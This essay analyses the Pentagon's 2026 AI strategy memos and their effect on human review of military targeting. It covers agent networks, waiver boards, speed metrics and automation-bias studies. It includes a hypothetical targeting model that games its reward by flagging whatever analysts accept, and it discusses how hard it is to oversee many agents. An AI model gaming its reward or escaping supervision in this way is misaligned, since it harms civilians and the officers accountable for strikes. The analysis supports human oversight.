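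These arguments support buying software quickly and automating much of the defense against drones. They are weaker for the building on the naval base. China's progress is a reason to have good targeting software, but it doesn't determine how long an officer should spend on target number 40. The best reply is that in a war with China, commanders might have to hit thousands of fixed targets in the first days, before the enemy can launch or move what is inside them. That could well be true, but analysts can build most of those target folders years in advance and then check what has changed since.

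### The orders that reach targeting

Agent Network is the project most closely tied to choosing targets. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as searching databases and drafting a plan. Hegseth wants them for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". That covers almost every step the building went through in the targeting cycle, from the commander's first aims to the strike. "Decision support" suggests that people still decide. "Kill chain execution" might mean only that software assigns an aircraft and passes on coordinates after a commander has approved the target, but the memo doesn't specify who approves what.

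Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI. Stanley called it a "semi-autonomous swarm development program". That label exempts the swarm from senior review under Directive 3000.09, but the exemption would end if developers later let the drones choose their own targets.

Each project has one accountable leader and had to show something to its users within six months. Other commands and agencies had to name at least three follow-on projects of their own, and the AI office ranks all the projects by "speed and impact". Hegseth also ordered a funding review of any exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use the systems and how much the systems affect the mission, so a commander who stops using a targeting program because it misidentifies clinics will lower its usage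 figures. The AI office could count wrong targets under "mission impact", but Hegseth didn't tell it to.

He also wants suppliers to make it possible to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This will be a main criterion when the Pentagon buys models. Commands don't have to switch models every month, and newer models often make fewer mistakes. But after a switch, officers wouldn't yet know which buildings the new model gets wrong. An officer who has learned over a year that the old model confuses clinics with barracks would have to start again, perhaps in the middle of a campaign.

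The memo is ambiguous about whether testing is itself a "blocker". Hegseth writes that the department must eliminate blockers "to" data sharing, authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. Taken literally, this means removing whatever delays testing, for example by giving testers more data or staff. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" implies that testing is one of those policies. A program manager who is behind schedule has a reason to prefer the second interpretation.

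Hegseth also gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services, and told it to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* warns contractors of tension between these requirements and common commercial safety guardrails. The Decoder reports that the Trump administration has already locked the AI developer Anthropic out of government systems after the company insisted on restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

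A reasonable argument for the terms is that elected officials answer for national defense, and a company shouldn't be able to rewrite the limits of a military operation through its terms of service. But the law of war doesn't explicitly require a person to approve every strike, so "any lawful use" can include a weapon that attacks without such approval. A supplier that accepts the terms can no longer use its contract to insist on more human control than the law requires.

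Finally, Hegseth directed the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. The obvious candidates are the department's five ethical principles for AI from 2020 and its responsible AI strategy from 2022. Courtney, a naval officer, recalls that the 2022 document rejected a "final check-in-the-box before fielding". It is less clear whether the order covers Directive 3000.09, which applies to autonomy in weapons whether or not they use AI. The memo's passage on responsible AI has the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", but its instructions concern ideological tuning and suppliers' usage policies, not the choice of targets.

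### "Imperfect alignment"

The memo's most quoted judgment is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth doesn't explain what "alignment" means here.

AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. Suppose engineers train a program to find missile stores by rewarding it whenever an analyst agrees with its suggestion. The program might learn that analysts usually agree when a picture shows a fence and some trucks. It would then do well in tests and later flag a clinic that gets regular deliveries. The program would be misaligned because it looks for whatever analysts tend to accept instead of missile stores.

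"Alignment" can also mean agreement among offices and policies. Hegseth uses the word this way elsewhere in the memo, when he calls the strategy "aligned with" the president's AI plan and wants existing guidance to match his directives. The disputed sentence comes from a passage on adoption rates, which fits this meaning. Under this reading, the risk would be that a command fields software before the lawyers, testers and other services have agreed on how to use it.

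The Decoder reads the sentence as being about the AI systems themselves. That seems the more natural reading in a memo about AI models, but the wording is ambiguous. On both readings, Hegseth accepts a risk that matters for targeting, either that a program pursues the wrong goal or that nobody has fully worked out how to use it.

Whether he is right depends on what the software does. A user can ask a translation tool again if it makes an odd mistake, so a month's delay may well do more harm than the mistake. But fixing a targeting program after it sends a bomb to the clinic won't help the patients. Hegseth also wants rapid iteration "where failure accelerates learning", which is a good rule for a simulator, where failures injure no one. The memo makes one comparison for all these uses, without estimating either risk.

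### Rules the memo never mentions

The memo's public text mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment in the use of force. The word "civilian" appears once, in a count of Pentagon personnel. The memo refers to classified annexes, which may contain more.

One reading is that the strategies left the rules on weapons unchanged. A general order to adopt technology faster doesn't normally cancel a specific rule about weapons, and an adoption strategy doesn't need to restate targeting law. Hegseth's contract terms refer to "lawful" use, and the memo doesn't change any statutes. Stanley's use of "semi-autonomous" also suggests that officials still sort weapons by the directive's categories.

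Critics can accept all this and still worry about the incentives. If a test director takes three more weeks to find out why a program keeps mistaking clinics for barracks, the delay will show up in that month's speed figures, but the memo prescribes no measure of the mistakes she prevented. An official who denies the AI office's request for data must justify the denial within seven days, but the memo sets no comparable duty for someone who fields a program early. Staff who notice which decisions require an explanation could start to favor speed without breaking any rule.

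The first reading is right about the law, and the second is at least plausible about behavior. The memo alone can't show how often officials will act on the incentives, because that depends on whether senior officials support the test director when she asks for her three weeks.

### Could the Barrier Removal Board waive Directive 3000.09?

Hegseth ordered the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering to establish a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The under secretary, Emil Michael, has stressed that the department historically used too little AI (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). Taken literally, the Board's authority could extend to Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, not a statute. This is an inference, since the memo doesn't explain how the Board's authority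 applies to the directive.

There are good reasons to doubt that the Board could waive the senior review of autonomous weapons. The directive already gives the Deputy Secretary a waiver for that review, and lawyers generally apply a specific procedure like this over a later, general one unless the later one clearly replaces it. The under secretary is also one of the three officials who carry out the first review, so if his Board could waive the review, he could bypass the other two. Hegseth could probably authorize this, but he would likely do so explicitly.

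The directive's testing duties look more exposed. Its own waiver doesn't cover them, and Hegseth mentioned testing when discussing blockers. A program office could ask the Board to drop a repeat test of a swarm's new software and present the request as a scheduling problem. The clause on human judgment wouldn't change, but commanders would know less about the weapon when exercising that judgment.

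The rules for targeting software that only ranks buildings are even easier to waive, because the directive mostly doesn't cover such software. Some of the rules for testing it come from department manuals. Courtney cites one that requires government testers to use data independent of the contractor's training data. Testers would use that data to discover that a program has never learned to recognize a clinic. Because this requirement comes from a manual, not a law, the Board could presumably waive it.

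The Board can't waive what Congress has put in a statute. The defense act of December 2025 ordered the department to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models. According to Courtney, the team must write standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. Although that duty is statutory, the standards themselves may not be, in which case the Board might be able to waive some of them.

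The available news reports and official releases through early December don't mention the Board waiving Directive 3000.09 or anything else. This is weak evidence that it hasn't done so, since the memo doesn't require the Board to publish its decisions. Courtney regards the Board as a body that deals with obstacles case by case after they arise. That would limit its reach, but it could also make each waiver small and hard for outsiders to notice.

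### From orders to tools

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the memo's deadline for first demonstrations. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Department of War's release, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The contractors include Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer company. The AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

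The release contains the assurances that the January memo lacks. It repeats the official position that the software doesn't select or strike targets by itself, and Stanley promises to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The department also promises testing and oversight "throughout development and fielding", so some tools were probably unfinished at launch. But a press release doesn't bind commanders, and this one doesn't explain whether an agent that drafts a strike on the building and ranks it above nine alternatives has selected a target.

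MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the network's first uses will include "predictive targeting". The article doesn't explain the term, which might mean forecasting where a launcher will next appear. It also says people will keep "supervisory roles". That sounds more like a human on the loop than in the loop, though they may supervise only the agents' searching and drafting.

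The agents may be hard to supervise. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official who works outside the program said that tracking the performance of every agent across the department is a major challenge, and conceded that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. By May, Stanley had counted more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. Most probably do office work, so the official's remark doesn't prove that Agent Network is out of control. But if one agent used in targeting retrieves an old record of the building, another summarizes it and a third ranks the result, someone has to be able to trace the mistake back to the record.

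Army Cyber Command describes a more cautious way to introduce AI agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that staff decide task by task what an agent may do alone, and expand its autonomy as it proves reliable, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now, a human is in the loop for all of the agents' work. The command runs networks and does not select bombing targets, but its approach shows that an officer can embrace AI and still require evidence before expanding its autonomy. On the same panel, the Army's principal cyber advisor cautioned against holding back "because of potential fears".

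### The Navy's measure of speed

The services have turned the January memo into their own plans. The Air Force published its AI strategy in April, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* describes it as directly aligned with the Pentagon's. The Navy followed in July with a "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence," which repeats the memo's sentence about imperfect alignment.

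The Navy's main performance measure is "Mean Time to Effect", which The Decoder explains as the time between capturing new data and producing a military response or adaptation from it. Navy planners describe a five-stage cycle in which the forces collect data, move it, classify it, build software with it and put the result to use. The result may be a strike, a software update or a new tactic. The Navy's chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, told GovCIO Media & Research that he wants to see whether the cycle of observing, deciding and acting can shrink to "infinitesimally small numbers".

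This is a sensible measure for a software update that helps a ship recognize a new drone, but for strikes, an average could mislead. If nine responses to drones take one minute each and one planned strike takes two days (2,880 minutes) because officers are checking a building, the mean is about 289 minutes. Halving the time for every drone response lowers the mean by less than half a minute, while cutting the building's review to one hour lowers it to about seven minutes. So the easiest way to improve the average is to shorten the slowest review, even though speed matters least for a strike on a fixed building. The Navy may well calculate separate averages for different missions or leave strikes out, but the measure still doesn't record whether the response was the right one.

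The Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) also describes a plan to "push risk determinations to the lowest level". People close to the work often understand a program's faults better than an admiral does, but they are also more junior and may find it harder to delay a deployment that the admiral wants.

DefenseScoop reports that the Navy also plans to have an "AI War Council" by the end of December, which will "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to rules on data sharing, classification and AI deployment. Deciding in advance can be better than improvising under fire, as the Joint Chiefs recognize for urgent targets. But it is dangerous to approve a change before anyone knows which software, enemy or town it will apply to.

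### Counter-drone approvals and Project Agincourt

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September also aims to make approvals faster. If an approving official doesn't act within 30 days, whoever made the request must notify Hegseth's office. When tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues, ExecutiveGov reports. Officials must also use test results and permissions from other services and federal agencies to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat.

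Shared test results save time, but the same threat can appear in different surroundings. A gun that is safe against a small drone over an empty training range may not be safe near a busy airport. However, ExecutiveGov reports a principle that the department won't count a system as a success unless its operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training and permissions. Since the memo also doesn't change the rules for firing these weapons, it fits the strongest part of the case for speed quite well, as long as officials don't treat results from one site as proof of safety at another.

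Project Agincourt, Hegseth's effort to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command, is broader. Owen West, who was leading the Defense Innovation Unit, runs the project. Hegseth's founding memo of 30 September also gives an existing Pentagon office for unmanned systems influence over what the services buy, how they test it and how they organize their forces, according to The National Law Review. That office can therefore shape autonomous weapons before the command exists.

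Congress controls part of the plan. The president can create the command and notify Congress afterwards, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate bill would set up a similar command with its own authority over operational tests, so the same command would promote autonomous systems and test whether they work in the field. Its officers would know the technology well but have a stake in the results.

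In a memo of 30 November, West and his deputy ordered the team to discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of December. Vincent reported that, according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass legislation. The secretary can delegate only powers he already has, but those may be enough for the command to start work.

The Army went into more detail in guidance of 1 October, calling for "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. That fiscal year begins in October 2027, when the new command is due to open. "Fires" are artillery, rockets and missiles, and the phrase could describe a launcher that drives itself while its crew still chooses the targets. If the Army instead wants launchers that select targets themselves, it has less than a year to get them through both senior reviews, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the reviews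 or the overdue update to Directive 3000.09 changes the requirement.

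## How can faster targeting shrink human review while the rules stay the same?

No public rule sets a minimum time for reviewing a target. The time depends on how many staff a command has, how many targets they must review and how long they spend gathering evidence. Software can change all of these, so it can lengthen or shorten the review without anyone amending Directive 3000.09.

### Where the saved hours go

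A small model shows how this works. Its numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real command. Let H be the staff hours available, N the number of targets, and a the hours of preparation per target, such as finding images and filling the target folder. Whatever is left goes to review, so the review time per target is

r = H/N − a

Suppose the staff have 1,000 hours. Without software, they handle 200 targets, spending four hours preparing each one and one hour reviewing it. The command then installs software that cuts preparation to six minutes per target.

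| Targets | Preparation per target | Review per target |
|---|---|---|
| 200, without the software | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 200 | 6 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| 909 | 6 minutes | about 1 hour |
| 2,000 | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 5,000 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

The same program can therefore give each target almost five times as much review as before, or a tenth as much, depending on how the commander uses the saved time. She can increase the number of targets to about 909, more than four times the old number, and still give each one an hour of review. At 5,000 targets, she would need 5,500 staff hours to do that. A person approves every target in every row of the table, so a human is always in the loop, and the directive classifies the weapons the same way throughout.

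She could also use the saved time to release staff. With 200 targets but only 100 staff hours, review again takes 24 minutes. The best-known result from the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that US commands use to process targets, is about staff numbers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in exercises to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war, with roughly 20 people compared with the cell's more than 2,000. That is an impressive gain in output per person, but it doesn't show how long anyone looked at each target.

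The old process may not have allowed much time for review either. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that 97 percent of the work used to be gathering data and only 3 percent analyzing it. Three percent of five hours is nine minutes. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigor. In the model, that is true as long as the list has fewer than about 909 targets.

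The public evidence suggests that commands have used much of the saving to handle more targets. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures describe capacity, which a command doesn't have to use in full. But Probasco also describes an Army ambition for firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour. If a 20-person cell made all of them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

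Some review time exists only because other work is slow. In air strike planning, staff lock the ranked target list 36 hours before the strikes, mainly because late additions disrupt the schedule for aircraft and crews. *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), proposes software that would redo the schedule quickly and so allow later changes. A commander could use it to strike a newly found launcher. But if staff add a fixed building six hours before takeoff, lawyers and analysts lose most of the 36 hours in which they could have raised doubts. Because the deadline wasn't meant to protect civilians, planners may not notice that they have removed a safeguard. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that leaders who see how fast the software moves information may underestimate how many people and how much time judgment still requires.

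Software companies have already run into this problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief wanted to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and human reviewers were increasingly approving them without comment. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes similar pressure across organizations and the risk that it will lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

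The evidence from public code projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review was less common for changes with traces of AI authorship, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very productive contributors may account for most of the gap.

### How many wrong targets get through

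Now suppose that 2 percent of the proposed targets are wrong, and that reviewers catch 90 percent of the wrong ones when they have an hour and 50 percent when they have six minutes. Both catch rates are assumptions, and the experiments on automation bias are a better guide to what people catch.

Of the original 200 targets, four are wrong, and reviewers miss 0.4 of them on average. Of 5,000 targets, 100 are wrong, and reviewers miss 50. If reviewers still caught 90 percent, they would miss only ten, so the longer list accounts for about ten wrong strikes and the shorter review for the other 40.

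Among other simplifications, the model treats all targets alike, although some need much less review time than others. If 4,500 of the 5,000 targets were vehicles far from any civilians and each needed only two minutes, the staff would have 42 minutes for each of the other 500 targets, all of them buildings. A short average review is therefore not alarming in itself, and the time spent on difficult targets is a more useful figure.

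The model also leaves out the work analysts put into many target folders years before a war, although someone still has to update those folders.

Errors also tend to cluster. All 100 wrong targets might come from one outdated map. A reviewer who spots the first clinic could search for every target drawn from that map and remove the other 99. But if the problem is equally hard to see in every summary, the reviewers may miss all 100. The average of 50 would be a poor prediction in either case.

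Some evidence suggests that quicker reviews don't let more errors through. He et al. found that developers reversed or repaired completed changes no more often than before. The AI may have written good code, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. But people also test code by using it, and they tend to complain when it crashes. A strike on the wrong building may destroy the evidence of the mistake, and the people who could report it may be dead or on the enemy's side of the front line. Low numbers of reported errors are therefore less reassuring in targeting than in software.

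### What reaches the reviewer's screen

A reviewer with a full hour may still do a poor review. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, argues that oversight also breaks down when people can't see the underlying data or when they work in a culture that rewards speed over verification. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

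Maven's image recognition draws a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the label. Some filter like this is unavoidable. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. But analysts who check boxes will mostly learn whether the labels are correct, and much less about anything outside the boxes, such as an ambulance parked nearby.

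Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, explains how a force can use AI to restrict an enemy's choices by filtering information and ordering options. Targeting software does both to the officer who uses it, usually to help. Manson's interview with GZERO Media includes an Army artillery targeter who began as a skeptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the machine had flagged each item. We can't tell from one soldier's experience how common this is, but it shows how someone can approve targets without knowing the reasons for them.

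Filtering evidence through a software summary leaves the reviewer less informed, even when there is plenty of time. A command could check for this by giving the full evidence for a random sample of approved targets to a second officer who hasn't seen the summary. If the second officer rejects many of them because of material the summary left out, the filtering is partly determining which targets get approved. A simpler sign would be that reviewers rarely open the original images, which a log could record.

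### Several reviewers, one record

Adding reviewers helps only if they can make different mistakes. Suppose three people must sign off on a target that is wrong, and each has a 50 percent chance of catching the error. If their checks are independent, the target gets past all three about one time in eight. If all three rely on the same outdated record and would all accept it or all question it, the target gets through half the time, as often as it would with one reviewer.

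Maven could make errors easier or harder to catch. According to CSIS, it brought together 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. An analyst can therefore compare a radar image with a drone video without walking to another terminal, which should expose some errors that went unnoticed when the systems were separate. But its users also share one synchronized picture of the battlefield. If the entry for the building on the naval base is wrong, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander will all see the same error, and their agreement may give each of them more confidence than it should.

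Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how staff might check less because they come to believe that the system "already cross-checks everything". That belief would be wrong if many of the 179 sources had copied the same old entry. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, three senators cited reports, not independently confirmed, that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in the strike at Minab, Iran.

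Faster targeting can leave reviewers with less independent evidence. Auditors could check for this by tracing each fact in a sample of target folders back to where it was first recorded. Five confirmations listed in a folder may all come from one source. Another sign would be several offices repeating the same unusual mistake, such as a misspelled street name, because people who had checked separately would be unlikely to all make it.

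### Credit for strikes but not for refusals

The main measures in Hegseth's strategy concern speed and use, and a targeting cell can face the same incentives on a smaller scale. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla judged Maven's progress at the 18th Airborne Corps by the efficiency of targeting rather than by software milestones. This made sense because it let the team change direction whenever soldiers found that a feature didn't help. But efficiency has to include the quality of the targets. If a cell gets credit for sending targets forward but not for taking a clinic off the list, its most careful officer will appear slower than the others.

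The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is better than a goal based on strikes because it counts dismissed targets as well as chosen ones. But an officer with 72 seconds to decide will still tend to accept a target if accepting takes one click and dismissing takes a written explanation.

Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying too much on numbers and cites the "body count" that US leaders used to measure progress in Vietnam. Counting processed targets risks a similar mistake, because the count is easy to produce but is a poor measure of whether the strikes achieved anything. The software company that doubled its output similarly measured completed changes, which captured the gain in speed but not the shift in reviewing from people to machines. Annett recommends that the military develop measures of decision quality.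 A good one for targeting would credit reviewers for correctly refusing a target.

Poor performance measures weaken the reviewer's authority. Reviewers are still formally allowed to reject a target, but they will expect to be penalized for it. A falling rejection rate would be a warning sign, but it isn't enough to show that this is happening, because rejections should also fall when the software improves. Auditors would need to recheck a random sample of the proposed targets before anyone strikes them. If they find as many wrong proposals as before while the reviewers reject fewer, the reviewers have become less willing or less able to refuse.

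### A new model before anyone knows the old one

An update can undo what officers have learned about a program's faults, even if it makes the program more accurate.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with a game. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI assistant that was right 80 percent of the time. They earned four cents for accepting correct advice and lost sixteen for accepting wrong advice. They could also ignore the assistant and get the right answer another way, which earned nothing. The assistant's mistakes followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares, so workers could learn when to trust it.

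Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85 percent. When the new version made new kinds of mistakes, the teams did worse than they would have with the old one, because people kept trusting it in cases it now got wrong until they learned which cases those were. The teams improved when the update removed old mistakes without adding new ones.

The players found out after every round whether they had been right, but a targeting officer may wait days for a damage assessment and may never learn that a building was a clinic. Relearning would therefore probably take much longer. Developers of Maven worked in 90-day cycles with the 18th Airborne Corps, while Hegseth's strategy aims to make new models available within 30 days of release. In May the Pentagon also increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, according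 to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Different suppliers' models may fail in different situations, so changing supplier could make more of an officer's experience obsolete than an ordinary update would.

Slow updates have drawbacks too. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Keeping a known fault because everyone is used to it would make no sense. Kane and Chaudhry also point out that operators may distrust a model they don't understand well and work around it. They would then disregard its correct warnings as well as its mistakes.

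Frequent updates leave reviewers knowing less about the tool and make it harder to hold them responsible for missing its errors. It would be unfair to blame an officer for missing a type of error that an update had introduced only days earlier. A command could test for the problem by giving the same officers a set of cases with known answers before and after an update. If they catch a smaller share of the new version's mistakes than of the old one's, their experience has gone out of date, even if the software's overall accuracy has improved.

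### Was targeting without AI any better?

Defenders of the software can reply that people working without it were also rushed and made terrible mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and note that mistakes persist despite large staffs and rigorous processes. Probasco describes firing without Maven as a manual process with many openings for error. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* goes further and suggests that algorithms could eliminate the errors people make when vetting targets.

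This objection is serious because the model started with an hour of careful review, and many real reviews before AI were surely shorter or worse. Software that replaces a tired analyst copying coordinates between eight screens may well save lives, even when the commander spends less time looking at the result.

The most striking evidence for the software comes from an Air Force experiment in September 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that human planners took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and only 48 percent of their plans were workable. The best AI tool took under a minute, and 97 percent of its plans were workable. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the officer in charge cautioned that the organizers had deliberately stressed the human planners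 and given them unfamiliar problems and stand-in data, while the company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted the briefing material for it. He also said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

An earlier experiment in the series had less clear results. AI tools produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the AI plans would have worked, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as the human planners, and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem from each company, and an officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to find the bad ones for a single problem.

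Both experiments tested whether a plan would work, not whether the building is still a missile store. DeepLearning.AI's article *Maven* gives results from older object-recognition tests, in which the software was right about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. The software has improved since, so these figures shouldn't settle the matter either.

A fair comparison would use past targets whose true nature investigators have since established, including some that looked military but weren't. Experienced teams would review them using familiar tools and data. Some teams would work without AI at their usual pace, some would use the software on the same number of targets, and some would use it on a list many times longer with the same staff and hours. Judges who didn't know which team had produced which results would count the wrong targets approved and the valid ones rejected.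 If the software helps on the short list but the advantage disappears on the long one, the problem is how the command used the time it saved.

The judges would also have to report both the error rate and the total. Suppose better software cuts the share of wrong proposals from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, and a six-minute review still catches half of them. Wrong targets would then make up 0.2 percent of the list, the same share as under the old process. But with 5,000 targets, that means ten wrong strikes on average, 25 times the previous average of 0.4. The rule of proportionality applies to one attack at a time, so a command could comply with it on every strike without anyone having to decide whether the larger total was acceptable.

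## How well do people check machine recommendations under time pressure?

Automation bias includes errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer commits an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, she might approve a recommended strike on a naval base building that is now a clinic, even though she has seen last month's photograph of patients at the door. She commits an error of omission if the software correctly proposes a warehouse as a target but doesn't warn that a school has opened next door, and she doesn't check because nothing prompted her to. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, such as ignoring a correct warning about the clinic.

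Much of the research comes from medicine, where Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of clinical decision aids in 2012. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* says that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time limits make automation bias more likely. Some measures can reduce it, but none reliably removes it.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with either ten or seven seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers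 randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who trusted AI less than average paid little attention to how well tested the algorithm was, while more trusting people followed it considerably more often if they heard it had been tested extensively.

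But changing an answer is sometimes right. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds correct, and guessing would have given about 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so these results are better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of who follows it when they shouldn't.

The results are also weak evidence about time pressure. People took the AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a more obscured aircraft, and either could have caused the increase.

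For *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured errors in the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and the comparison group in 9 percent.

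Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, which would overstate how well people resisted bad advice. When the researchers analyzed only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. These figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when the software is wrong.

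The paper also reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 percent of rounds, about the same as the public, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This is less convincing because the count of rejections probably includes many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets' 229 "rejections" come to roughly nine in ten of the rounds with right advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that some people may have kept their answers out of confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the machine.

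The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. They were still better at resisting wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for this difference and for knowledge of AI. Military training may explain that advantage, but the experiment can't establish this because the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar.

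### Officers who distrusted the software

In the experiments closest to real targeting, military personnel showed aversion to AI advice instead of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a detailed replica of an AI targeting system. Its abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier posted on his blog (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, whose aversion was stronger when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

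*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) appears to describe the same research, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, complains that legal scholars often assume without evidence that officers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

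His complaint is fair, and the study is strong evidence against the view that soldiers automatically defer to computers. But it compares how readily people approve strikes proposed by software and by humans, not how well they catch mistakes. If officers approved 60 percent of the software's wrong targets and 70 percent of the analysts', they would be averse to the software but still let most of its errors through.

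In an Australian experiment, machine advice made no statistically significant difference to trainee officers' decisions, whether the advice was right or wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, gave 81 trainees control of a simulated remote gun in August and September 2024. In each of 12 video clips, a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers, and the participant had about 20 seconds to decide whether to shoot. The advice appeared in some clips as labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

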